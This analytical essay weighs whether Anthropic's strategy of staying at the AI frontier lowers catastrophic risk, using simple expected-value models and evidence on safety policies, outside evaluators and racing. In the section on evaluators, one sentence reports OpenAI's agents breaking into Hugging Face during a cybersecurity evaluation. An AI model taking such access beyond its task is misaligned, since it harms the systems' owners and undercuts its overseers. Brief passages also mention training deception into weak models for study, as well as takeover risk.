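# Judging the build-to-steer strategy of frontier AI labs under deep uncertainty

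## The strategy and the meaning of deep uncertainty

The build-to-steer strategy is to stay among the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to influence how the world builds and governs it. Its clearest advocate is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's leaders accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which here means an irrecoverable disaster such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI systems. The company still works at the frontier, which means both the most capable models at a given time and the few developers that make them. The term "build-to-steer" is descriptive and implies no view on whether the strategy is sound.

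Disagreement about the strategy is about whether the world is safer with such a company at the frontier than without it. If the probability of catastrophe in each case were known, comparing the two would settle most of the question. No estimates of these probabilities are generally accepted, so judging the strategy requires an exact statement of the argument and a way to reason without reliable odds.

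### Anthropic's statement of the strategy

Askell and Carlsmith give the most compact version of the argument in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants its models to have. They concede that the company occupies a "peculiar position", since it develops a technology that it believes may be among the most dangerous in history. They call this "a calculated bet" rather than a contradiction. They argue that if powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, labs that put safety first should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

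Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a longer account in two essays in the autumn of 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a "middle way" between declining to build AI, which deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which is reckless. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recalled the "theory of change" behind Anthropic's founding, which was that a company could reduce the risk from everyone's models as well as its own by building carefully. Both essays also called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it.

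In the November essay, Amodei's standard of success is that the overall risk from AI be lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Anthropic could meet this standard even if its own models added some risk, as long as its effect on the rest of the industry reduced risk by more. The standard is hard to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

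### Three claims inside the argument

The case for the strategy combines three claims that could be true or false independently. The research claim is that serious safety research needs frontier models. The influence claim is that a leading lab shapes how other labs behave. The replacement claim is that a worse actor would lead if the careful lab stepped back.

The fullest defence of the research claim is still Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It begins from a general view of science, that researchers make little progress without close contact with the thing they study, and then gives four reasons why small models are a poor substitute for large ones:

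- The most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles, is one of the examples.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, since the models they worry about are future ones.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

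A footnote adds that access to someone else's model as a paying customer is not enough, because some of the research requires a lab to develop the systems itself.

Anthropic presents this as a judgement about present circumstances. The same document grants that one could imagine a world in which small models were adequate for safety research. Anthropic's researchers had some success in reverse-engineering small language models, and they planned to train dangerous traits such as deception into models too weak to do harm, so that they could study those traits safely. The research claim is therefore strongest for problems that appear only at scale. It also supports being near the frontier more than leading it, because Anthropic said it wanted to avoid safety research confined to systems "far behind the frontier".

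Amodei argues in the September essay that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) on those models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei calls current models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is good support for the view that capable models matter to safety research, but it also means that researchers already have a great deal to study. Amodei also argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, the needs of safety research give a lab a reason to keep working with the strongest existing models, but much less reason to hurry towards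 stronger ones.

The influence claim is called the "race to the top". Amodei describes several ways it might work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once a lab publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which puts pressure on competitors to match those practices. Published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Askell and Carlsmith add that revenue pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

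Amodei's main example is recruitment. Amodei says many candidates joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and were asked to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, those companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice. This is first-hand testimony about a plausible mechanism, but it comes from the head of the company whose strategy is at issue, and Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies. The companies' interest also doesn't show that they adopted the practice, or that risk measurably fell.

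Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that a careful company should demonstrate that responsible practices are possible and let competition spread them. The phrase is easy to misread, and Amodei denies that the aim is to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Yet Amodei also acknowledges "a real tension", because the leading company has more influence over others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company behind the leader can still exert some influence, according to a footnote.

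This admission matters more to the assessment than the denial does. A lab that does not intend to race can still speed up its competitors, because they respond to its products and research results whatever its motives. Anthropic recognised the problem in 2023, when it wrote that it must avoid safety-motivated research that accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies. At that time it generally did not publish its capabilities research, and it had held back the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. In 2026 Amodei judged that Anthropic had navigated the tension imperfectly but that its record "validates the overall strategy". A reader can doubt this without doubting Anthropic's sincerity, since the disagreement would be over the size of two opposing effects, both hard to measure.

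The constitution's wager applies only if powerful AI is coming regardless, and that condition depends on the replacement claim. For the claim to hold, other developers must be able and willing to carry on without the careful lab, they must be less careful than it is, and its departure must give them a larger role. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and each country not to slow down unilaterally. This supports the view that one lab's withdrawal would not stop the others, but it does not establish that AI would arrive on the same date or in the same form. The pressure also comes partly from the frontier labs themselves, including the careful ones.

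It also matters who the worse actor is. Askell and Carlsmith have in mind developers less focused on safety, which could include a domestic competitor. Amodei's essays focus more on authoritarian states, which "we must not allow" to build AI first. The two concerns require separate evidence. Evidence that a commercial rival takes fewer precautions doesn't show how close an authoritarian government is to the frontier, and several companies in democratic countries could hold a lead over such a government with or without Anthropic. The concern with who builds AI first is also in some tension with the denial that the strategy is a rush. Amodei's answer is to combine pacing with export controls, so that democracies could keep their lead by holding others back, without relying on speed alone.

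The three claims support somewhat different conduct, so evidence for one is not evidence for the whole strategy. A lab that relied only on the research claim could stay a little behind the leaders and release few products. A lab that relied on the influence claim would have reason to seek leadership and commercial success, which brings the greatest danger of acceleration. Under the replacement claim, a lab has reason to stay only while its rivals would continue without it, and that reason would weaken if they all agreed to slow down.

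### How far other developers share the argument

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made a version of the influence claim. Its charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, says the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to effectively address the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It quoted the same line from the charter in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general defending its plans to restructure (OpenAI, 2025).

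In its charter, OpenAI does not claim that a worse actor would otherwise lead. It promises instead that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise implies that leadership is a means to an end, and that OpenAI should give it up once somebody else can serve the same end.

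In the more recent *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), leaves out the earlier argument about the cutting edge and writes that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He now bases more of the case on iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each. This is a reason to build and release AI gradually, but a company could accept it without believing that it had to lead.

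Google DeepMind is a weaker match for the strategy. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shares the worry about competition. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, his July 2026 essay, describes the field as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. But the essay justifies building AGI by its benefits to science, medicine and the economy. Hassabis looks to a new American standards body for steering, which would test frontier models and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown. The essay does not argue that DeepMind must lead to influence the others. Anthropic is therefore the only one of the three whose own statements contain all the parts of the argument.

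### Options, states and expected value

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, provides the terms for testing such an argument. An *option* is a course of action open to the chooser, who may be a person or an organisation. A *state* is a way the world might be that affects how each option turns out, and the chooser does not know which state is the true one. An option and a state together produce an outcome.

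Suppose a family living beside a river is deciding whether to insure its house against flooding. The options are to insure or go without, and the states are a year with a serious flood and a year without one. Insurance costs $1,500 a year and covers all damage, and a serious flood would cause $100,000 of damage.

The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With *n* states it is

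EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each *p* is the probability of a state and each *v* is the value of the option's outcome in that state. If a century of measurements shows a serious flood about once in a hundred years, going without insurance has an expected value of 0.01 × (−$100,000) + 0.99 × $0, or −$1,000 a year. Insuring has a value of −$1,500 whatever the river does. By expected value alone the family should go without, although it may reasonably buy the policy anyway if a flood would ruin it. The two options come out equal when the yearly chance of a flood is 1.5 percent, and above that figure insurance has the higher expected value.

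### Knight's distinction

The calculation depends on the century of measurements. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished situations like this from those with no such basis. He used *risk* for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with fair dice, or by counting results across many similar cases, as insurers do. He used *uncertainty* for situations so unusual that there is no suitable group of past cases to count.

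Now suppose a company builds a dam of an untried design upstream of the house, so the old river measurements no longer apply. One engineer puts the yearly chance of a serious flood at one in a thousand and another at one in twenty, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The expected yearly loss without insurance is $100 on the first estimate and $5,000 on the second, so under the same rule the family should go without insurance in the first case and buy it in the second. The family could still settle on 2 percent and do the calculation, but it would have no good reason to choose 2 percent over 1 percent, and the decision depends on that difference.

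Under *deep uncertainty*, or Knightian uncertainty, nobody can give a well-founded single probability to the outcomes that matter. People can still know a good deal. The family knows what a flood would cost, that a dam could fail, and that some designs are safer than others.

Several statements by the labs themselves suggest that AI catastrophe may belong in this category. Distinguished researchers disagree about whether AI systems will seek to escape human control, and in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis concluded that "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk". Anthropic wrote in 2023 that even the near-term behaviour of AI systems was very difficult to predict and that the safety of future systems seemed harder still. It said that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The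 same document gave no figure for catastrophe, though it did estimate a likelihood of more than 10 percent that Anthropic would develop broadly human-level AI within a decade. Anthropic could extrapolate that estimate from trends in computing power and spending, and it still described the estimate as partly intuition.

In his November essay, Amodei objects to the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This point is related to Knight's distinction but separate from it, since Knight's concerns whether anyone has the evidence to measure the probability. The family by the river might lower its chance of being flooded by building a wall and still not know what the chance was, before or after. Expected value can accommodate Amodei's point by giving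 each option its own probability of disaster, but somebody then has to supply a well-founded probability for every option instead of just one.

The build-to-steer strategy could be justified even when figures are missing, because Amodei's standard is comparative. We can sometimes know which of two options is better without knowing the quantities involved. For example, a sound flood wall is better than a cracked one at any plausible river height. But being at the frontier is supposed to remove some risk through research and influence while adding some through acceleration, and it is not evident that the balance comes out the same way under every reasonable estimate. To call the strategy "a calculated bet", as Askell and Carlsmith do, is to assume that someone can calculate enough to justify it. Is the strategy still justified if the probability of catastrophe is not well defined?

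## Writing the argument as an expected-value claim

Whether a missing probability undermines the argument depends on where that probability enters it. Written as numbered premises, the case for staying at the frontier is:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not the careful lab is at the frontier, and their work carries some risk of catastrophe.
2. A lab at the frontier removes a share of that risk, through research and influence that it could not achieve from elsewhere.
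3. The lab's presence also adds some risk, because it speeds up the race.
4. The risk removed is larger than the risk added.
5. The lab should choose whichever option leaves the world with the lower risk of catastrophe.

Therefore, the lab should stay at the frontier.

Premise 1 is the replacement claim. Premise 2 combines the research and influence claims, and premise 3 is the downside that Amodei acknowledges. These three premises don't guarantee premise 4, so a defender of the strategy has to establish it separately. Premise 5 is a value judgement. A person could accept the first four premises and still think it wrong for a private company to expose everyone to a risk of extinction without their consent.

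The comparison also has to specify a starting date. Amodei's comparison with a world without Anthropic is partly about the company's record, but a lab deciding what to do today has to compare staying with leaving today. Only future influence and future acceleration count in that decision, because leaving will not undo any acceleration the lab's earlier models caused, and other developers can keep using the safety methods it has already published.

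### The simplest model

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a safety-focused lab is not at the frontier. Let *i* be the *influence effect*, the share of that risk that the lab removes by being there. Let *a* be the *acceleration effect*, the risk that the lab adds by speeding up the race. The influence effect is net of any danger from the lab's own models.

If the lab leaves, the risk is *r*. If it stays, the risk is *r* − *ri* + *a*. Now give a catastrophe the value −*L* and every other future the value 0. The expected values are:

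EV(leave) = −rL

EV(stay) = −(r − ri + a)L

Staying is better by (*ri* − *a*)*L*, which is positive whenever

r × i > a

The size of the loss, *L*, affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better, as long as the futures without a catastrophe are equally good either way. If staying also brought other large benefits, they would need their own term.

Suppose *r* is 20 percent and *i* is 10 percent. The lab's influence then removes 2 percentage points of risk. If acceleration adds 1 point, the total falls from 20 to 19 percent and the lab should stay. If *i* is only 4 percent, influence removes 0.8 points, the total rises to 20.2 percent, and the lab should leave. The two options carry equal risk when *i* is 5 percent.

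These numbers are illustrative, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. The table gives the risk removed, in percentage points, for some values of *r* from 1 to 50 percent and *i* from 1 to 20 percent.

| Risk without the lab (*r*) | *i* = 1% | *i* = 4% | *i* = 10% | *i* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

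The largest benefit is a thousand times the smallest. An acceleration effect of 1 point falls well inside this range, so we cannot determine from the model alone whether staying raises or lowers the risk.

The model also has the odd consequence that the more dangerous people think AI is, the more readily they should support building it at the frontier. If *a* is 1 point, a person who puts *r* at 1 percent can never favour staying, because even a lab that removed all of the original risk would only break even. A person who puts *r* at 50 percent should favour staying if the lab removes more than 2 percent of the risk.

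### When acceleration scales with the risk

This consequence comes from holding *a* fixed while *r* changes. Adding 1 percentage point to a risk of 1 percent doubles it, while adding 1 percentage point to a risk of 50 percent increases it by only a fiftieth. A lab's proportional effect on the risk is unlikely to vary that much. Acceleration does harm mainly by leaving people less time to make AI safe, and the lost time should matter little if that task is easy and a great deal if it is hard.

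It is therefore more natural to let acceleration multiply the risk. Let *k* be the proportion by which acceleration raises whatever risk remains after the lab's influence. The risk if the lab stays is then

r(1 − i)(1 + k)

and staying is better when this is less than *r*. Dividing both sides by *r* gives the test

(1 − i)(1 + k) < 1

The probability of catastrophe, *r*, has dropped out of the test. With *i* at 10 percent and *k* at 5 percent, the product is 0.945, so staying removes 5.5 percent of the risk, whatever the risk is. It lowers a risk of 20 percent to 18.9 percent and a risk of 1 percent to 0.945 percent. With *i* at 4 percent and *k* still at 5 percent, the product is 1.008, so staying slightly raises the risk at every value of *r*. When both effects are small, the test is roughly whether *i* is larger than *k*.

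Under this assumption, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent should agree on whether the lab should stay, if they agree on *i* and *k*. The strategy could then be justified without a well-founded value for *r*, but it would still require estimates of influence and acceleration, which are also hard to measure.

The formula needs a small correction when risk is high. If *r* is 90 percent, *i* is zero and *k* is 20 percent, it gives an impossible 108 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead uses a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened already. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. A cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), which is about 11 percent here. If influence and acceleration multiply the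 cumulative hazard, the risk in the 90 percent example rises to about 94 percent. The test for staying does not change.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a race model with a similar cancellation. The risk of catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing. This result describes the competitors' incentives. Even if every competitor had an incentive to race, one lab's presence could make the world safer or more dangerous, which is what the test above is meant to determine.

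### The size and sign of acceleration

Gan's model gives a sense of how large the acceleration effect could be. It follows identical labs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Gan fits the model to a published scenario's 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three racing labs. With two labs, the model gives a 53 percent chance.

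In this model, a third lab raises the risk only by making the labs race harder, so the increase is close to a pure acceleration effect. The risk rises from 53 to 75 percent, which is a *k* of about 42 percent. To offset that, the third lab's influence would have to remove about 29 percent of the risk, more than the largest value of *i* in the table. A fourth lab raises the risk only from 75 to 81 percent, because by then every lab is already spending as much on capabilities as the model allows. That lab would need an *i* of only about 7 percent. On these figures, the harm from one more competitor depends heavily on how many labs are already racing.

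Gan warns that the calculation does not estimate the effect of adding a real lab. It also gives every lab the same fixed safety effort, so it leaves out the influence that the build-to-steer strategy relies on. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. But in some versions of the model, society is better off when a cautious public developer enters. Anthropic is a private company with investors, so this result supports its case only to the extent that the company behaves like such a developer.

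Even the sign of *k* is open to dispute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting technological progress is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Faster progress can then lower the total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. They model technology in general, so their result does not show that faster AI development is safer, only that *k* could be negative.

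The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause as keeping a lab at one level of danger for longer while computing power keeps growing, so the lab then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In this model, an early pause lowers total risk, but one that starts after about month 13 raises it. The result for early pauses assumes that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

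### What Carlsmith, Karnofsky and Dickens dispute

Three people who take the possibility of catastrophe seriously have reached different conclusions about staying at the frontier. They disagree mostly about influence, acceleration and what would happen if a lab left, and much less about *r*.

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, explained why he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He gave a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's future, and he thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or contributing to that outcome. He still judged the company net positive in expectation. His reasoning has the same form as the test *r* × *i* > *a*. Frontier companies can do some valuable things that others cannot, such as studying alignment on the strongest models and giving the public credible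 evidence of danger. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighed the harm of its contribution to the race.

The two views are consistent, because a company can lower a very high risk and still leave it very high. Carlsmith did not think that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, justified the current risk of building it. He thought the only viable defence of building it was that someone else might do so anyway. That defence depends heavily on premise 1, and he supported coordinated restrictions that would make the premise false.

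Carlsmith also identified two ways to overestimate *i*. One is to ignore what Anthropic's staff would do if the company didn't exist, perhaps safety research at a university or in government. The influence effect should include only what they achieve beyond that. The other is to expect the company to take helpful actions that would badly damage its business. He was less sure than he wanted to be that Anthropic was net good, and he was about to join the company and expected to accept shares in it. He considered the question carefully but did not put numbers on the benefits or harms.

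Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who also moved to Anthropic, mainly disputes the size of *k*. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he argues that too many AI developers do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. He therefore rejects the common picture in which all the labs would like to slow down and race only because the others do. He thinks that if Anthropic withdrew, these developers would welcome their better chance of winning and hire people who wanted to stay at the frontier.

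Karnofsky extends the argument to everyone who shares his concerns. If they all stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow slightly, because fewer talented people would be working on capabilities. He would welcome the slower pace in itself, but says of them all staying away, "On net, I think this would be a bad thing." In the model, *k* is positive but smaller than *i*.

Karnofsky also thinks, however, that a slowdown would be more valuable now than ten or twenty years ago, when people would have done little with the extra time. The harm from acceleration depends on how much a lab's presence shortens the time available and on how valuable that time is. In a crowded field, one lab's presence shortens it less, but on Karnofsky's own view the time has become more valuable. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published a year after the interview, also describes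 pressure against slowing down unilaterally, which is closer to the picture he rejects. But the employees' wishes do not establish what their companies would do.

The interview also contains the most serious objections to a large *i*. One is that the most reckless developer may determine the outcome, so it would help little if several others copied Anthropic's precautions. Karnofsky agrees that this objection would hold if nobody copied them. If most leading companies did, he expects their AI systems to have far more resources than a reckless minority and to be able to contain it, much as police usually contain criminals. He grants that biological weapons could be an exception, since a small group might do enormous damage with them.

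The other objection is that safety measures may achieve almost nothing until they pass some critical threshold. Karnofsky calls this the "logistic success curve" and finds it unconvincing. If it is right, though, the comparison depends on *r* again, because the worlds where AI is most dangerous are also the ones where modest improvements help least. Suppose there are two equally likely states, an easy one where *r* is 2 percent and *i* is 20 percent, and a hard one where *r* is 60 percent and *i* is 2 percent. If *k* is 5 percent in both, the overall risk is 31 percent if the lab leaves and about 31.7 percent if it stays. Staying increases the risk even though the average influence effect is 11 percent, more than twice the acceleration effect, because nearly all the danger is in the hard state, where the lab does more harm than good. The probability of catastrophe drops out of the comparison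 only if *i* and *k* are the same in every state.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and the company's success matters to him financially. He says he is not neutral. He also does not think the present situation is safe. He gives roughly even odds that things go well if humanity stays reckless, according to the summary that Wiblin, his interviewer, published with the conversation.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, argues for the opposite choice: one of the leading companies, no matter which, should close and announce that the reason is that its technology could end the human race. Dickens argues partly that *i* is small. Dickens thinks that the companies' safety research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, that many kinds of safety research do not need frontier models, and that researchers could study existing models or arrange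 access to other companies' newest ones. Anthropic held in 2023 that paid access would not be enough for some of this work, so it and Dickens disagree about premise 2.

Dickens also challenges something the model has so far taken for granted, which is that a lab's departure would leave the risk at *r*. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed out of fear of its own product would send governments a strong signal. It might also persuade other developers that coordination was possible. Let *e* be the share of the risk that such a departure removes. Staying is then better only if

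(1 − i)(1 + k) < 1 − e

With *i* at 10 percent and *k* at 5 percent, the left side is 0.945, so leaving is better once *e* exceeds 5.5 percent. The comparison still doesn't depend on *r*, but leaving is now a stronger alternative to staying.

Dickens concedes that a shutdown would probably not lead directly to regulation or an agreed slowdown. The argument can still hold, because in this example any chance of success above 11 percent favours shutting down if success would halve the risk. Dickens also suggests that a company could spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out, which would preserve some of the influence it would lose by closing.

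Several readers who replied to *A frontier AI company should shut down* doubted that the signal would work. The public might see the announcement as a losing company's excuse. A rival might tell investors that AI was now powerful enough to frighten a competitor, and then promise to build it more safely. Another reader expected the American government to demand the company's models and give them to whoever was best connected. In any of these cases, *e* could be zero or negative. The closest precedent readers found for such a closure was the clothing company Patagonia, which gave most of its shares to a climate charity but stayed in business. The effect of a shutdown is therefore uncertain in Knight's sense.

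## Checking whether a place at the frontier steers the industry

If Anthropic influences other developers, some of them should have adopted practices because Anthropic adopted them first, and if it speeds them up, some should have trained or released models earlier than they otherwise would have. There is evidence of both effects, but most of it shows only that one event followed another, and several of the events had other likely causes.

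### The spread of safety policies

The best-documented case is the frontier safety policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework of if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards. The policy grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

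In a February review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) took some of the credit. It wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had built filters much like its own against biological weapons. It added that the principles behind such policies had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI did publish its framework within a few months, in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took longer, publishing its own in May 2024.

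The order of events fits the influence claim, but the idea did not come from Anthropic alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls working with METR in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, to develop and pitch the basic idea. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, might have persuaded OpenAI and Google DeepMind even if Anthropic had not existed. Governments were also pressing companies to adopt such frameworks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish them, and that promise could explain many of the later ones.

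Anthropic may still have made a difference. Companies are probably more willing to accept a non-profit's proposal once a competitor has tried it, and Anthropic showed that a company could work under such a policy and stay competitive. It is reasonable to think that some frameworks appeared sooner, or in a stronger form, because of Anthropic, but much less reasonable to credit the company with all 11.

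Adoption counts towards the influence effect only if it also reduces risk, and Anthropic reported disappointments on this point. It had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a capability threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. This left the company with a weak case for asking others to take burdensome precautions.

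The clearest success was inside Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant as they are to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He was unsure whether the result justified all the effort. The safeguards make Anthropic's own models less dangerous, but they affect other companies' models only if those companies copy them.

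### Recruits and outside evaluators

In Amodei's account, recruits told rival companies which practice had drawn them to Anthropic, which gives practices a way to spread without pressure from METR or governments. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "a cool dynamic" but worries that recruits may cite a practice because they think it is the right thing to cite, since people who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture. A rival could then misjudge how much the practice matters to recruitment.

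The sample is also one-sided. Rivals hear from people who turned them down for Anthropic and explained why at Amodei's request. Candidates who preferred another lab for its pay or speed have no such reason to write to Anthropic's competitors. Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Other people could check the claim if he named one practice and the date a rival adopted it.

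Embedded evaluators are a more recent case with clearer dates. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks and called on governments to require such evaluators at other frontier companies.

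On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Reuters later reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline.

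Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". The steps are only partly similar, because an auditor can examine a company's controls without an employee's daily access, and Amodei's proposal relied on that access to verify what happens during training.

The timing also makes it hard to give Anthropic's example much of the credit. Amodei's essay and the accord appeared in the same month, and the American government had been moving towards outside scrutiny since the spring. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a sharp change from the government's earlier approach in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to the official notice from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards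 reduced or removed so that evaluators can test them thoroughly. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which Nolan (2026) covers in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei gave this incident as one of two reasons for the September proposal, but it could also have influenced the other companies and the White House directly.

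The companies may also have had self-interested motives. At the White House, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that reading, the companies accepted audits because doing so required little of them.

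Anthropic could still have shaped the accord as one of the six companies involved. This would be influence through access to government rather than by example, and it gives some support to the view that a company needs to be large and successful to be heard. But Nvidia, whose main business is chips, also signed, so leading in frontier models was not the only way to be included.

### Faster models and faster rivals

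Most of the published figures measure only a lab's own speed, not its effect on other labs' speed. The two can differ, because a fast lab might leave its rivals' plans unchanged and a cautious one might alarm them into hurrying.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

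This estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it does not show how fast OpenAI or Google would be moving if Anthropic had closed. Amodei writes that AI began to advance drastically faster around the summer of 2026, and that AI's growing ability to build its successors was driving this across the industry. If so, the other labs might have sped up anyway. Anthropic's presence would then add to the danger mainly through its own models and its competitors' responses to them.

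Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. Withholding it may well limit that speedup, but outsiders then have to take more of the assessment on trust. This weakens one of the ways Anthropic hopes to influence the industry, which is by publishing detailed analyses of risk.

Capability scores show how close the leading companies are. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point lead equaled about four months of progress at that rate. On November 17, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's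 newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it.

Eight days is far too short to develop a frontier model, so OpenAI must have been working on GPT-6.2 Astra long before it saw Fable 5.2. Anthropic's release could at most have affected when OpenAI released a model it already had. The near-tie is weaker evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic than that neither company would leave a large gap at the frontier if it disappeared. This supports the replacement claim, and it also suggests that one company's departure would not slow the frontier by much. The near-tie does not show that the pressure between the companies is small, because it also gives each of them a reason to worry about losing its place.

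More direct evidence comes from 2022, when Anthropic was trying to be careful and was holding back the first version of Claude, which it had already trained. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023), published in The Atlantic, reports that rumours spread within OpenAI that year that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. That November, OpenAI's leaders told employees to launch one within weeks, and the result was ChatGPT. If the account is right, a lab can accelerate a rival without releasing anything, because the rival responds to what it expects. The account does not establish how much later OpenAI would otherwise have launched a chatbot, and other companies were also working on them.

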